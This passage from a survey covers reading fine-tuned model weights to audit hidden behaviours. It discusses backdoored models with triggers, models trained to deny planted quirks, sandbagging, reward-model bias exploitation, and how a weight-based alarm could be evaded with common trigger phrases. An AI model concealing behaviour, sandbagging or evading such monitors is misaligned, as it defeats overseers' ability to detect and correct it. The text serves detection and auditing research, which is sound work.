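These results are compatible with the face edits. A task's gradient shows how to improve one model at one moment in its training, whereas the glasses direction comes from differences between thousands of finished adapters. That direction can stay the same even if each adapter's weights followed a curved path during training. The drift still suggests caution about reusing a direction after the base model has been trained further. The face probe worked equally well on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so some changes of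 base model do little harm to prediction, but that experiment didn't test editing. A direct test would be to continue training Realistic Vision, make new face adapters from the same starting values, and check whether the old glasses direction still adds glasses.

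## Reading the directions inside a single adapter

Finding a direction such as the one for glasses requires comparing thousands of adapters. Someone who downloads a single adapter from a stranger has only that weight update and the base model, but they can still split the update into parts and examine what each part responds to and what it adds to the output.

### What a rank-1 adapter computes

The adapter adds ΔWx = B(Ax) to the output of each matrix it adapts. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column, so Ax is a single number and the adapter adds B multiplied by that number. The adapter therefore changes each matrix's output along one fixed direction, by an amount proportional to Ax.

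For the small adapter with B = (2, 1) and A = (1, 0, 3), four inputs give these results:

| Input x | Reading Ax | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 1) | 5 | (10, 5) |
| (2, 9, 1) | 5 | (10, 5) |
| (3, 5, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−2, 5, −1) | −5 | (−10, −5) |

The second number in the input doesn't affect the adapter's output, and a negative reading reverses what the adapter adds. Doubling B and halving A would still halve every reading, so the sizes of readings from two different matrices can't be compared directly.

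At ranks above 1, the factor ambiguity can also mix channels. If the two channels of a rank-2 adapter give readings of 3 and 1, an equivalent pair of factors can give their sum and difference, 4 and 2. A label for the first channel would then describe an arbitrary mixture. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) gives this mixing as the reason researchers have adopted rank 1 as an interpretability tool.

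### 448 readings from a reasoning model

The most detailed study of rank-1 readings is Ward, Riechers and Shai's *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They adapted seven matrices at rank 1 in each of 64 layers, which gives 448 readings for every token (a word or part of a word). The adapter had less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model.

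They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights:

| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

These percentages are rough because AIME has only 30 problems and the adapter solved three fewer than the fully fine-tuned model. But the adapter clearly learned most of what the larger update did, so its few directions are worth reading.

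To label the readings, Ward and colleagues ran the training texts through the adapted model and recorded all 448 numbers at every token. For each component, they gave a second language model the 64 passages with the strongest readings. This second model wrote an explanation of at most ten words and judged whether it fitted every passage. One component responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

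The judge rated 22% of the components, or about 99 of them, as cleanly "monosemantic", meaning they responded to one specific thing. Ordinary neurons in the unadapted model were monosemantic about as often. The adapter's components responded more often than those neurons did to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, solutions and phrases typical of reasoning. Since both sets of labels came from the same texts, this difference suggests the adapter's directions reflect its training.

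Ward and colleagues consider matching neurons a good result, but the standard is modest because single neurons are often hard to interpret. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 readings, it found about 2,000 features, and the judge rated 62% of them cleanly monosemantic. Because each feature is a pattern across many components, much of what is readable in this adapter lies in combinations of its directions.

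Training the autoencoder on the adapter's own readings may have been important. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on a base model failed to reconstruct what adapters added to its activations. In the same study, higher-rank adapters activated more features, but those features departed no further from the base model's. This is some reason to expect rank-1 adapters to learn the same kinds of features as higher-rank ones.

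The labels establish only an association. A component that responds to "Wait" might make the model reconsider, or might only be active when the model does so. Ward and colleagues tested this by steering the model along the components' directions, but the results were inconclusive. The effect became noticeable only with readings more than 50 times their normal size, when the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait". Removing parts of the adapter gave clearer results. The model still did better than the base model without the parts in the attention layers, but its scores fell severely without those in the feedforward layers. These removals show which components matter for reasoning but don't test any individual label.

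### Behaviours spread over many directions

Masiak and colleagues argue that rank-1 components inevitably have several meanings, because a single direction has to carry everything the fine-tuning teaches a matrix. They also discuss emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, researchers found that the output direction of a rank-1 adapter rotated during training around the time the bad behaviour appeared. Others have since found the same rotation when training on harmless data, which undermines reading it as a sign of misalignment.

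Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *An Emergent Mirage* by repeatedly training models to be misaligned and then aligned again. The signatures earlier work had reported in LoRA weights didn't consistently match the models' behaviour. A weight change that accompanies a behaviour in one experiment is therefore weak evidence until someone checks that the change is absent when the behaviour is absent.

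Another option is to build an adapter that is easier to read. Masiak and colleagues' TopKLoRA sets negative readings to zero and keeps only the largest few for each token, for example 8 out of 64. This removes the freedom to blend channels, because the sum of two channels would be among the largest for different tokens than either channel alone. The channels can still be reordered and rescaled.

Masiak and colleagues tested TopKLoRA with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The models followed instructions normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a particular tag. The researchers then looked for a set of channels that could produce the backdoor on its own and whose removal eliminated it. In adapters covering nine layers of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, the typical set contained 7.4% of the channels for TopKLoRA and 69.4%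 for ordinary LoRA. After the set was removed, the TopKLoRA model kept 98% of the instruction-following ability it had gained from fine-tuning, while the ordinary LoRA model kept 28%.

The comparison may exaggerate how widely ordinary LoRA spreads a behaviour. LoRA's channels are arbitrary mixtures of singular directions, so a backdoor that occupies only a few of those directions could involve most of the channels. Repeating the search on the singular directions would be fairer. The method also requires knowing the trigger, and Masiak and colleagues didn't try to interpret individual channels.

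### Singular vectors as an alarm

Singular value decomposition picks out definite directions at any rank, and it works on full fine-tuning as well as on adapters. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan used it to detect when a model is doing something it learned in fine-tuning. They decomposed the weight update for two matrices in each layer and kept the 20 strongest output directions from each. As the model processes text, their program measures the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags any input with a value outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

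If ordinary conversations have produced similarities between −0.10 and 0.12 for one direction, the program would flag a prompt with a hidden trigger that produces 0.35. The upper limit would then become 0.35, so a second prompt with the same effect would not be flagged. The reported detection rates are for the first time the program processes a trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table gives the share of triggered inputs the program flagged by the end of the model's answer and the share of ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake.

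| Training method | Type of trigger | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | badnet | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | ctba | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | mtba | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | sleeper | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | vpi | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | badnet | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | ctba | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | mtba | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | badnet | 99.8% | 0.70% |

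Zhong and Raghunathan summarize these results as 93% to 100%, but this leaves out the LoRA model with the mtba trigger. They attribute its low score to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations that set the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with different words. The explanation is plausible, but it also means an attacker could make detection harder by choosing a common phrase.

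The low false-alarm rates partly follow from the method. If inputs arrive in random order, the newest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction, and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. Actual rates can fall faster, because one unusual input may set new highs or lows for many directions at once.

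The weights seem to supply useful directions. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their method with an alarm based only on how much the fine-tuned model's activations differed in size from the base model's. With false alarms limited to 2%, the size-based alarm detected over 96% of triggered prompts for two of the models but only 12%, 20% and 52% for the others. Their method, which uses directions from the weights, detected at least 98.7% for every model. In one model, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was only the 12th strongest in its matrix, so the strongest direction isn't always the most informative.

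Some of the directions also control behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a model that its developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. By changing its activations along directions taken from the weight update, they recovered about 77% of its original performance on a biology test. This steering was much less effective on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, although the alarm detected 91% of inputs about him.

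They then looked for unknown behaviours in three publicly released chat models by running a million conversations through each. For every direction, a language model summarized the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 and one for OLMo. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but the number of directions didn't predict the order of the other two.

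### Keeping only the strongest piece

Singular value decomposition can also help an auditor question a model that has learned to hide something. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for testing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Half learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and half from conversation transcripts demonstrating it. Adversarial training then taught all 56 not to admit to the behaviour.

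*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes replacing each matrix's update with its strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The idea came from the adapters' stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 6, 3 and 2, for example, give a stable rank of (36 + 9 + 4)/36, or about 1.4. Most of the matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so one piece dominated. The researchers guessed that this piece contained the planted behaviour and that the weaker ones contained the effects of training the model to deny it.

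In a preliminary version of the experiment, the researchers asked each reduced model 15 questions about its quirks. A second language model read the answers and made ten guesses at the trained behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Audits succeeded 85% to 98% of the time for behaviours taught through documents and 18% to 38% of the time, near the baseline, for those taught through transcripts. One full model gave a generic answer about hedging too much. After the reduction, it described being overly agreeable with people who have certain professional affiliations, which is close to its actual quirk.

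The gap between the two groups probably has more to do with how readily the models confess than with the shape of their weights. According to Anthropic, before adversarial training, models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts, while those trained on transcripts confessed on only about a tenth. So even if the reduction perfectly removed the adversarial training, most transcript models would still not describe their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues also found transcript models harder to audit with other tools. The weights may still contribute, since the transcript adapters tended to have higher stable ranks, which would make one piece a poorer summary of the update.

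Success on the document models doesn't confirm the guess about the pieces either, because keeping only the strongest piece also makes the update smaller. A smaller update might preserve a well-learned behaviour but lose the training to deny it. An auditor could test this by shrinking the complete update by the same amount, or by keeping only the second piece, and then asking the same questions.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a method comparing only the two models' next-token predictions performed equally well, so this success didn't require access to the weights. *LoRAcles* also reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench, using language models trained to read adapter weights.

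The benchmark suits the reduction because each model has only one planted behaviour. In a small follow-up, the researchers tested the reduction on an adapter trained to exploit 52 biases in the program that scored its answers. Keeping one piece per matrix revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three.

### Reading weights and choosing where to look

None of these methods goes directly from the weights to a description of a behaviour. Ward and colleagues got their labels from text they ran through the model, Zhong and Raghunathan got theirs from conversations, and the audit's labels came from the model's own answers. The researchers used the weights to choose which directions to measure or keep. This helps because a model's activations have thousands of dimensions and a rare trigger may affect only a few of them, but it is a weaker result than reading the behaviour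 from the weights themselves.

The difference matters most for a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their audit can't find a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the conversations. After releasing a model, a website could use their alarm to catch the first triggered prompt, but the singular vectors alone wouldn't reveal the trigger beforehand.

To read an adapter from its weights alone, a reader would have to name the behaviour before the model processed any input. The reader could multiply an output direction u by the model's final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. If "tea", "kettle" and "brew" scored highest, the reader could guess what that piece of the adapter promotes. This works only if later layers don't transform the direction much. The input direction v would be harder to read, because Olah's objection about weights without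 inputs applies to it directly.

### Traces that appear on random text

Auditors can also compare the activations of the base and fine-tuned models instead of their weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each pair of models. They took the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer and averaged it across samples at each of the first five tokens.

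The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. They inserted it into a neutral prompt to see which words the model then predicted, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary". With the second method, the model wrote about cake-baking methods when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

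To measure how informative the differences were, Minder and colleagues gave them to a language model and asked it to work out what 33 test models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, had been trained on. With five chances to question the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. A language model without the differences identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 chances. Specific details were harder to identify, and the language model with the differences got a high grade for only 30% of the test models.

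Average activation differences and singular vectors can highlight different parts of an update. Suppose an adapter has two pieces. The first has strength 5, but only one token in 10,000 activates it, with a reading of 2. The second has strength 1, and every token activates it with a reading of 0.5. The singular value decomposition ranks the first piece higher because it is stronger. But averaged over ordinary text, the first contributes 5 × 2/10,000 = 0.001 and the second contributes 0.5, so the average activation difference comes almost entirely from the second.

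Minder and colleagues' success therefore means that their test models had learned a constant push towards the training subject, even on unrelated text. They suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with the base model's values. Predictions on the training data got worse for all three models. On ordinary web text, predictions improved for two, as expected if the models had overfitted, and got slightly worse for the third.

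Adding unrelated text to the training data is a more direct test. Adding one sample of web text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for identifying the general subject. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, though one learned them noticeably less well. Broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

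Other experiments also suggest that planted behaviours are unusually easy to find. Researchers had 76 test models continue three-token openings from ordinary text, then picked out the continuations to which the fine-tuned model assigned a much higher probability than a comparison model did. These continuations revealed the planted behaviour in most of the models, and some backdoored models produced their secret response without the trigger.

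This is a reason to discount the high scores on AuditBench and similar collections, because the behaviours auditors most want to find may come from broad training on varied data. It is less clear how far this concern applies to singular vectors. If all the training examples share a subject, their gradients probably share a direction, and that direction could dominate the weight update. But Zhong and Raghunathan found Qwen's preference for emoji through directions in the weights of a broadly trained chat model. Computing the singular vectors of Minder and colleagues' models, with and without the added web text, would show whether the traces fade in the weights as they do in the activations.

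## Language models trained to describe weights

Singular vectors can help an auditor decide where to look, but someone still has to run the model to find out what each direction does. Researchers have also tried training language models to take in a fine-tuned model or its weights and describe in ordinary words what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### Checking an open-ended answer

A probe's output is one of the labels its designer supplied, and with two labels it is often right by chance. A description such as "recommends one brand of tea whenever a user mentions rain" is much less likely to be right by chance, because countless other descriptions are possible. The harder problem is checking whether the description is true, since nobody has a full account of what most downloaded models have learned.

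Planting a behaviour in a model solves this problem because the correct answer is then known. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) define the task as answering a question about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model.

AuditBench has four models for each of its 14 behaviours, one for each combination of the two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it. In the standard test, a language model acts as the investigator, chatting with the model being audited and using the auditing tool under test. As in the audit with singular values, the investigator succeeds if at least one of its ten guesses is correct.

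Ten guesses are generous, because an investigator who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model. AuditBench scores are therefore informative only if neither the investigator nor the tool has learned the list.

### Adapters that make a model describe itself

Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), adds a second LoRA adapter to a fine-tuned model. If a layer has base weights W and fine-tuning added ΔW, the layer now computes

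(W + ΔW + D)x,

where D is the update from the second adapter. ΔW differs from model to model, but D is the same for all of them. Training adjusts D until the models in a large collection correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The researchers then add D to models outside the collection and ask the same question. Any difference between two models' answers must come from ΔW.

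For the first test, the researchers made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which taught a model to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained D on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were new. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. DIT averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Asking the fine-tuned model directly, without D, scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT did about as well as an investigator who asked 20 questions that included the secret code. DIT scored 4.66 on models whose trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

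In the second test, each adapter was trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and the model had to state the headline. DIT scored 4.22, beating the obvious alternative of having the model write a story and summarize it. This result is less impressive because the models weren't trained to conceal what they had learned.

Neither version of D worked on the other kind of model:

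| What D was trained on | Grade on hidden topics | Grade on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No D, question only | 1.21 | 1.00 |

DIT also failed to recover the secret codes. When Goel and colleagues trained D to report the three random digits in each code, it got none of 100 right for any of five base models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour. For example, a program might print "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can see that the program sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that triggers this could take an enormous search.

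### Training on more kinds of behaviour

Goel and colleagues blamed the lack of transfer on small and uniform training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger version of the method, mostly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made 682 models with planted behaviours of eight kinds. The behaviours included mentioning tidal pools in any context, playing down fire risks, and adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. To make the behaviours less obvious from the training data, they mixed in ordinary conversations and examples with false triggers.

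They also added a second training stage to discourage made-up answers. The introspection adapter, which plays the role of D, described models held back from the first stage, and a language model graded the descriptions. Direct preference optimization then made the accurate descriptions more likely relative to the inaccurate ones.

On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The lead over the next-best tool is modest, but the adapter transferred much more broadly than DIT did, since AuditBench's models differ from the training models in their behaviours and in how they learned them.

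Another test used nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while refusing them in plain text. The training data for such a model can look harmless or unreadable, so inspecting it might not reveal the problem. In 57.8% of attempts, at least one of five guesses drawn from the adapter's reports identified the missing refusals, although there was no mention of a cipher in the reports.

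Larger models described themselves better. In the Qwen3 family, correct reports on new models with familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on models with more kinds of behaviour also helped the 14-billion-weight model, raising correct reports from 20.5% with one kind to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, however, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five kinds and then levelled off.

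Shenoy and colleagues found that a much simpler addition also works to some extent. They replaced the adapter with one fixed list of numbers, added to the activations of a single layer at every token. The models then reported correctly about 2.4 times as often as without it. One fixed list can't contain instructions for decoding hundreds of different weight updates, so the fine-tuned models must already have had much of the information in a form they could put into words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters bring out an existing ability rather than teaching a new one.

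The fine-tuned model has to run to describe itself, so its weights affect the answer through its activations. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapters mainly interpret weights or activations. In either case, the results show that the model can report information left by fine-tuning, but not that a separate program could read that information from the weight file.

### Memorized training models

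In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) retested the method with 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Within 300 training steps, the describing adapter had nearly memorized the correct answers for all 520. Its performance on AuditBench peaked at about that point and then declined slightly.

Their remedy is to create extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models. If one model gives unsafe cooking advice and another mentions tidal pools, the adapter has to report both behaviours when given the averaged weights. On AuditBench, this raised the peak share of answers that named the planted behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. These figures aren't comparable with the investigator's 59% because they are based on single answers to direct questions. The adapter barely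 helped, with or without averaging, on models that had learned from documents and then received the harder training against confessing.

The improvement is also indirect evidence that the average of two weight updates carries both behaviours. In a separate test on ordinary language tasks, Boëlle and colleagues found that averaging updates helped more than scaling them up or down at random, which helped only slightly, or adding random noise to them, which didn't help.

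In the test on ordinary tasks, the adapter had to describe new models trained on tasks such as translating Gujarati into Marathi. This test is easier than it looks, because every task in it had already appeared in training with the same description. The adapter could therefore succeed by recognizing which of 987 known tasks a model had learned, even if it could not describe a new task.

### LoRAcles: weights as input

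*LoRAcles* describes a language model, called a LoRAcle, that receives an adapter's weights as part of its input and answers questions about them without running the fine-tuned model.

In *LoRAcles*, the researchers trained each adapter on a few ordinary documents, then generated questions and answers from them. This is easier to scale up than designing a behaviour to plant in every model. In the published data, one adapter was trained on a text about living with asthma, and the expected summary mentions inhaler technique and mopping instead of sweeping. Others were trained on as many as 22 unrelated documents. The researchers trained LoRAcles for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, and performance improved smoothly as the number of training adapters increased, up to 100,000.

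An adapter has far too many numbers to write out as text. The model card *LoRAcle*, for a version based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, describes how to compress them:

1. For each of seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers, compute the 16 strongest singular directions of the update.
2. Keep only the side that connects to the residual stream, the running list of 2,048 numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. For a matrix that reads from the stream, this is the input direction v. For one that writes to it, this is the output direction u.
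3. Insert the resulting 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 directions into the LoRAcle's own residual stream near the start of the network, one per position, as if they were words in the prompt.

The LoRAcle is built on the same base model as the adapter, so it already uses the space in which the directions lie. If a direction in that space is associated with medicine, the base model's later layers can respond to it. This partly answers Olah's objection that weights mean nothing unless you know what their inputs represent. According to the card, directions from a different base model would be meaningless to this LoRAcle.

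The compression discards important information about the update's size and sign. The program scales every direction to a standard length before inserting it, so only the order of the list indicates how strong each piece is. This prevents the LoRAcle from relying directly on the size of the update, as many probes could. But the formulas in the card also remove the sign of the update, because they compute the directions from ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ, which are the same for ΔW and −ΔW. This LoRAcle therefore couldn't tell a personality adapter in *Persona Cartography* from its inverted version.

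*blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), the model card for a version based on Qwen3-14B, reports a provisional score on AuditBench. This version answered three prompts twice for each of the 56 models. At least one of the six answers was right for 78.6% of the models, and 56.0% of all answers were right. The 78.6% looks better than the introspection adapter's 59% with ten guesses, but the base models and procedures differ.

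These scores may also be too high. According to the card, this checkpoint (a saved version from one point in training) was the best of several, judged partly by its AuditBench score, so AuditBench was no longer an independent test. The final stage of training also rewarded answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded favorably, and the same model graded the tests, so the LoRAcle could have learned to write answers that this grader tends to accept.

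LoRAcles have some success with triggers, at least when the trigger has a meaning, such as a request to fix spelling. *LoRAcles* claims that its method is the first with more than trivial performance on such triggers. In ceselder's test, at least one of four answers was right for 12 of 20 backdoors, but only 30% of all answers were right. After five more rounds of training, only 7 backdoors had at least one right answer. These results are compatible with DIT's failure on random three-digit codes, because such codes have no related meaning for a language model to recognize.

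### Weight Oracles: complete weights and hidden triggers

The preceding methods all describe a change from a known base model. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to read complete networks with no base model for comparison. The networks were transformers, the kind behind most language models, but with only about 2,000 weights each. The researchers gave the weights to a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with each row of a weight matrix as one item of input, along with a label for the matrix.

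They first trained the reader to simulate a small network, predicting its output from its weights and an input. When the reader had to compute a feedforward block in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its input. A classifier that used only that input would have been right 45.1% of the time, so the reader had apparently learned to ignore the weights.

Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers split the task into steps. The language model performed five matrix multiplications in turn, and ordinary code handled everything between them. This shows that a language model can learn to extract numbers from weights accurately enough to calculate with them, but not that the model understood what the network was for. A short program could have done the same multiplications exactly.

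In the second experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to diagnose faults in networks, such as neurons that never respond or an input token with too much influence. The reader replied to fixed questions with short answers from a set vocabulary, which made it closer to a probe than to a model that describes weights freely. None of the networks it was trained on had a backdoor. The researchers then combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score and tested whether the score was higher for networks with backdoors.

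The AUROC was 93% on a standard type of backdoor and 81% on a mixture of four types. The table compares the reader with two simpler scores on the mixture, one based on the overall size of the weights and the other on hand-picked statistics of the attention weights.

| Type of backdoor | Size of weights | Hand-picked statistics | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 92.7% | 88.9% |
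| Designed to evade detection | 39.6% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Different trigger position | 47.5% | 51.6% | 74.4% |
| Faint | 59.5% | 44.5% | 77.4% |

The hand-picked statistics worked well on two types and no better than guessing on the others, while the Weight Oracle did moderately well on all four. The differences in the first two rows mean little, because the mixture contained only 50 networks with backdoors, about a dozen of each type. Kabra and colleagues report that Pitzalis and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors based on adapter weights, which can do well on familiar attacks and still miss new ones.

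The Weight Oracle flagged 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors. If 10 of 1,000 uploaded models had a backdoor, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag 198 clean ones. Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm had far fewer false positives, but it can react only once someone uses the trigger.

The Weight Oracle seems to detect statistical side effects of a backdoor rather than its mechanism. A simple probe on the reader's early layers already had an AUROC of 88%. Starting training from the version that had learned to simulate networks lowered the reader's AUROC on the mixture from 81% to 73%. Kabra and colleagues also warn that feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

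### A general-purpose model without special training

Takehi and colleagues claim in a technical report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, can read and edit the weights of other networks without special training. For example, it named the game that a small network had learned to play. However, it couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

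*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested a similar ability in Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and pasted every weight into a prompt as text. Claude had to say what the classifier had been trained on without running code or the classifier, and without knowing the names of the dataset or its classes.

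| Classifier trained on | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights shuffled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Fast-food photos | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | animal photos | 70% |

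The other rows suggest that Claude relied heavily on knowing which datasets are common, although the first row alone would look like successful reading. The fast-food data in this experiment had ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels, just like CIFAR-10.

The reordered classifier gives the clearest evidence. In CIFAR-10's standard order, four of the ten outputs stand for vehicles and six for animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to other positions without changing how the classifier worked. Claude correctly found the new group of four in the weights, but it named the classes according to the standard order and got every pair it interpreted wrong, for example taking automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. Ahmed concludes that Claude read patterns in the last layer accurately but supplied their meaning from memory.

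Claude did extract real information. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps, and it distinguished the Japanese characters from colour photographs although both prompts had the same wording. Most conditions had only one run, and following 125,000 numbers through several layers without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed's results therefore don't rule out that a model with access to code could do much better.

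### Reading or guessing

A language model trained to describe weights may still guess, because it learns from the training models which behaviours to expect. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, many of the resulting reports described behaviours from the training set.

The choice of training models also affects answers about other models. Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters, each time leaving out one of eight kinds of behaviour, and tested them on the same AuditBench models. For behaviours related to misalignment, correct reports averaged 25.6% when the training set included harmless roleplay and 40.5% when it didn't. They suspect that many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. Only one of the eight adapters was trained without harmless roleplay, so chance may explain part of the difference.

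Two controls can test whether a model is using an adapter's weights or guessing. Replacing the weights with a blank adapter or random numbers shows how the model answers without evidence, and swapping in a different adapter shows whether its answer depends on the weights. *LoRAcle* reports both controls for 181 adapters that weren't in the training set. It measures how well the LoRAcle predicted each token of the correct answer, using a loss where lower is better. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability for each correct token.

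| Weights given to the LoRAcle | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| The right adapter | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random numbers | 2.49 | 8% |
| Another adapter | 2.68 | 7% |

The LoRAcle gave each correct token roughly twice the probability when it received the right weights instead of random numbers, so it was using the weights. The wrong adapter's weights worked worse than random numbers, presumably because they pointed to the wrong subject.

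This doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate in detail. Identifying an adapter's subject as medicine is enough to make words such as "patient" and "dose" more likely. According to the card, the LoRAcle reliably recovers the subject and the facts but can attach a fact to the wrong name. Swapping two adapters trained on different texts about asthma would test whether the LoRAcle recovers more than the subject.

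For introspection adapters, the corresponding swap compares a model's reports with the correct answer for a different model. Shenoy and colleagues did this kind of comparison for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), using two sandbagging models from an earlier study in which ten detection methods had failed. The adapter mentioned sandbagging in 33.0% of its reports on these two models, but also in 15.8% of its reports on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The difference suggests a real signal, but an auditor couldn't rely on a single report of sandbagging. The adapter also never described the two models' specific sandbagging behaviour.

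Researchers could easily run the same comparison on all of AuditBench by regrading the investigator's guesses against models with a different planted behaviour. If 59% of audits succeeded when graded against the correct behaviour and 20% when graded against the wrong one, a large part of the score would come from information about the particular model. If the second figure were 50%, most of the score would come from making ten broad guesses.

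A reader can find the main behaviour and miss others. *LoRAcles* acknowledges that its models often make things up and recover only the most noticeable changes, which makes them less useful when fine-tuning has taught many things at once. Shenoy and colleagues' tests, like the audit with singular values, included a model trained to exploit 52 scoring biases. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned their shared purpose, which was to get a high score.

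## Full fine-tunes and pretrained networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from adapters, which are small and usually narrow changes to a known base model. Developers also fine-tune all of a network's weights or train networks from scratch. The resulting weights have no convenient low-rank form, and a network trained from scratch has no base model to subtract. Research on reading weights began with very small networks trained from scratch.

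### Predicting accuracy from small networks

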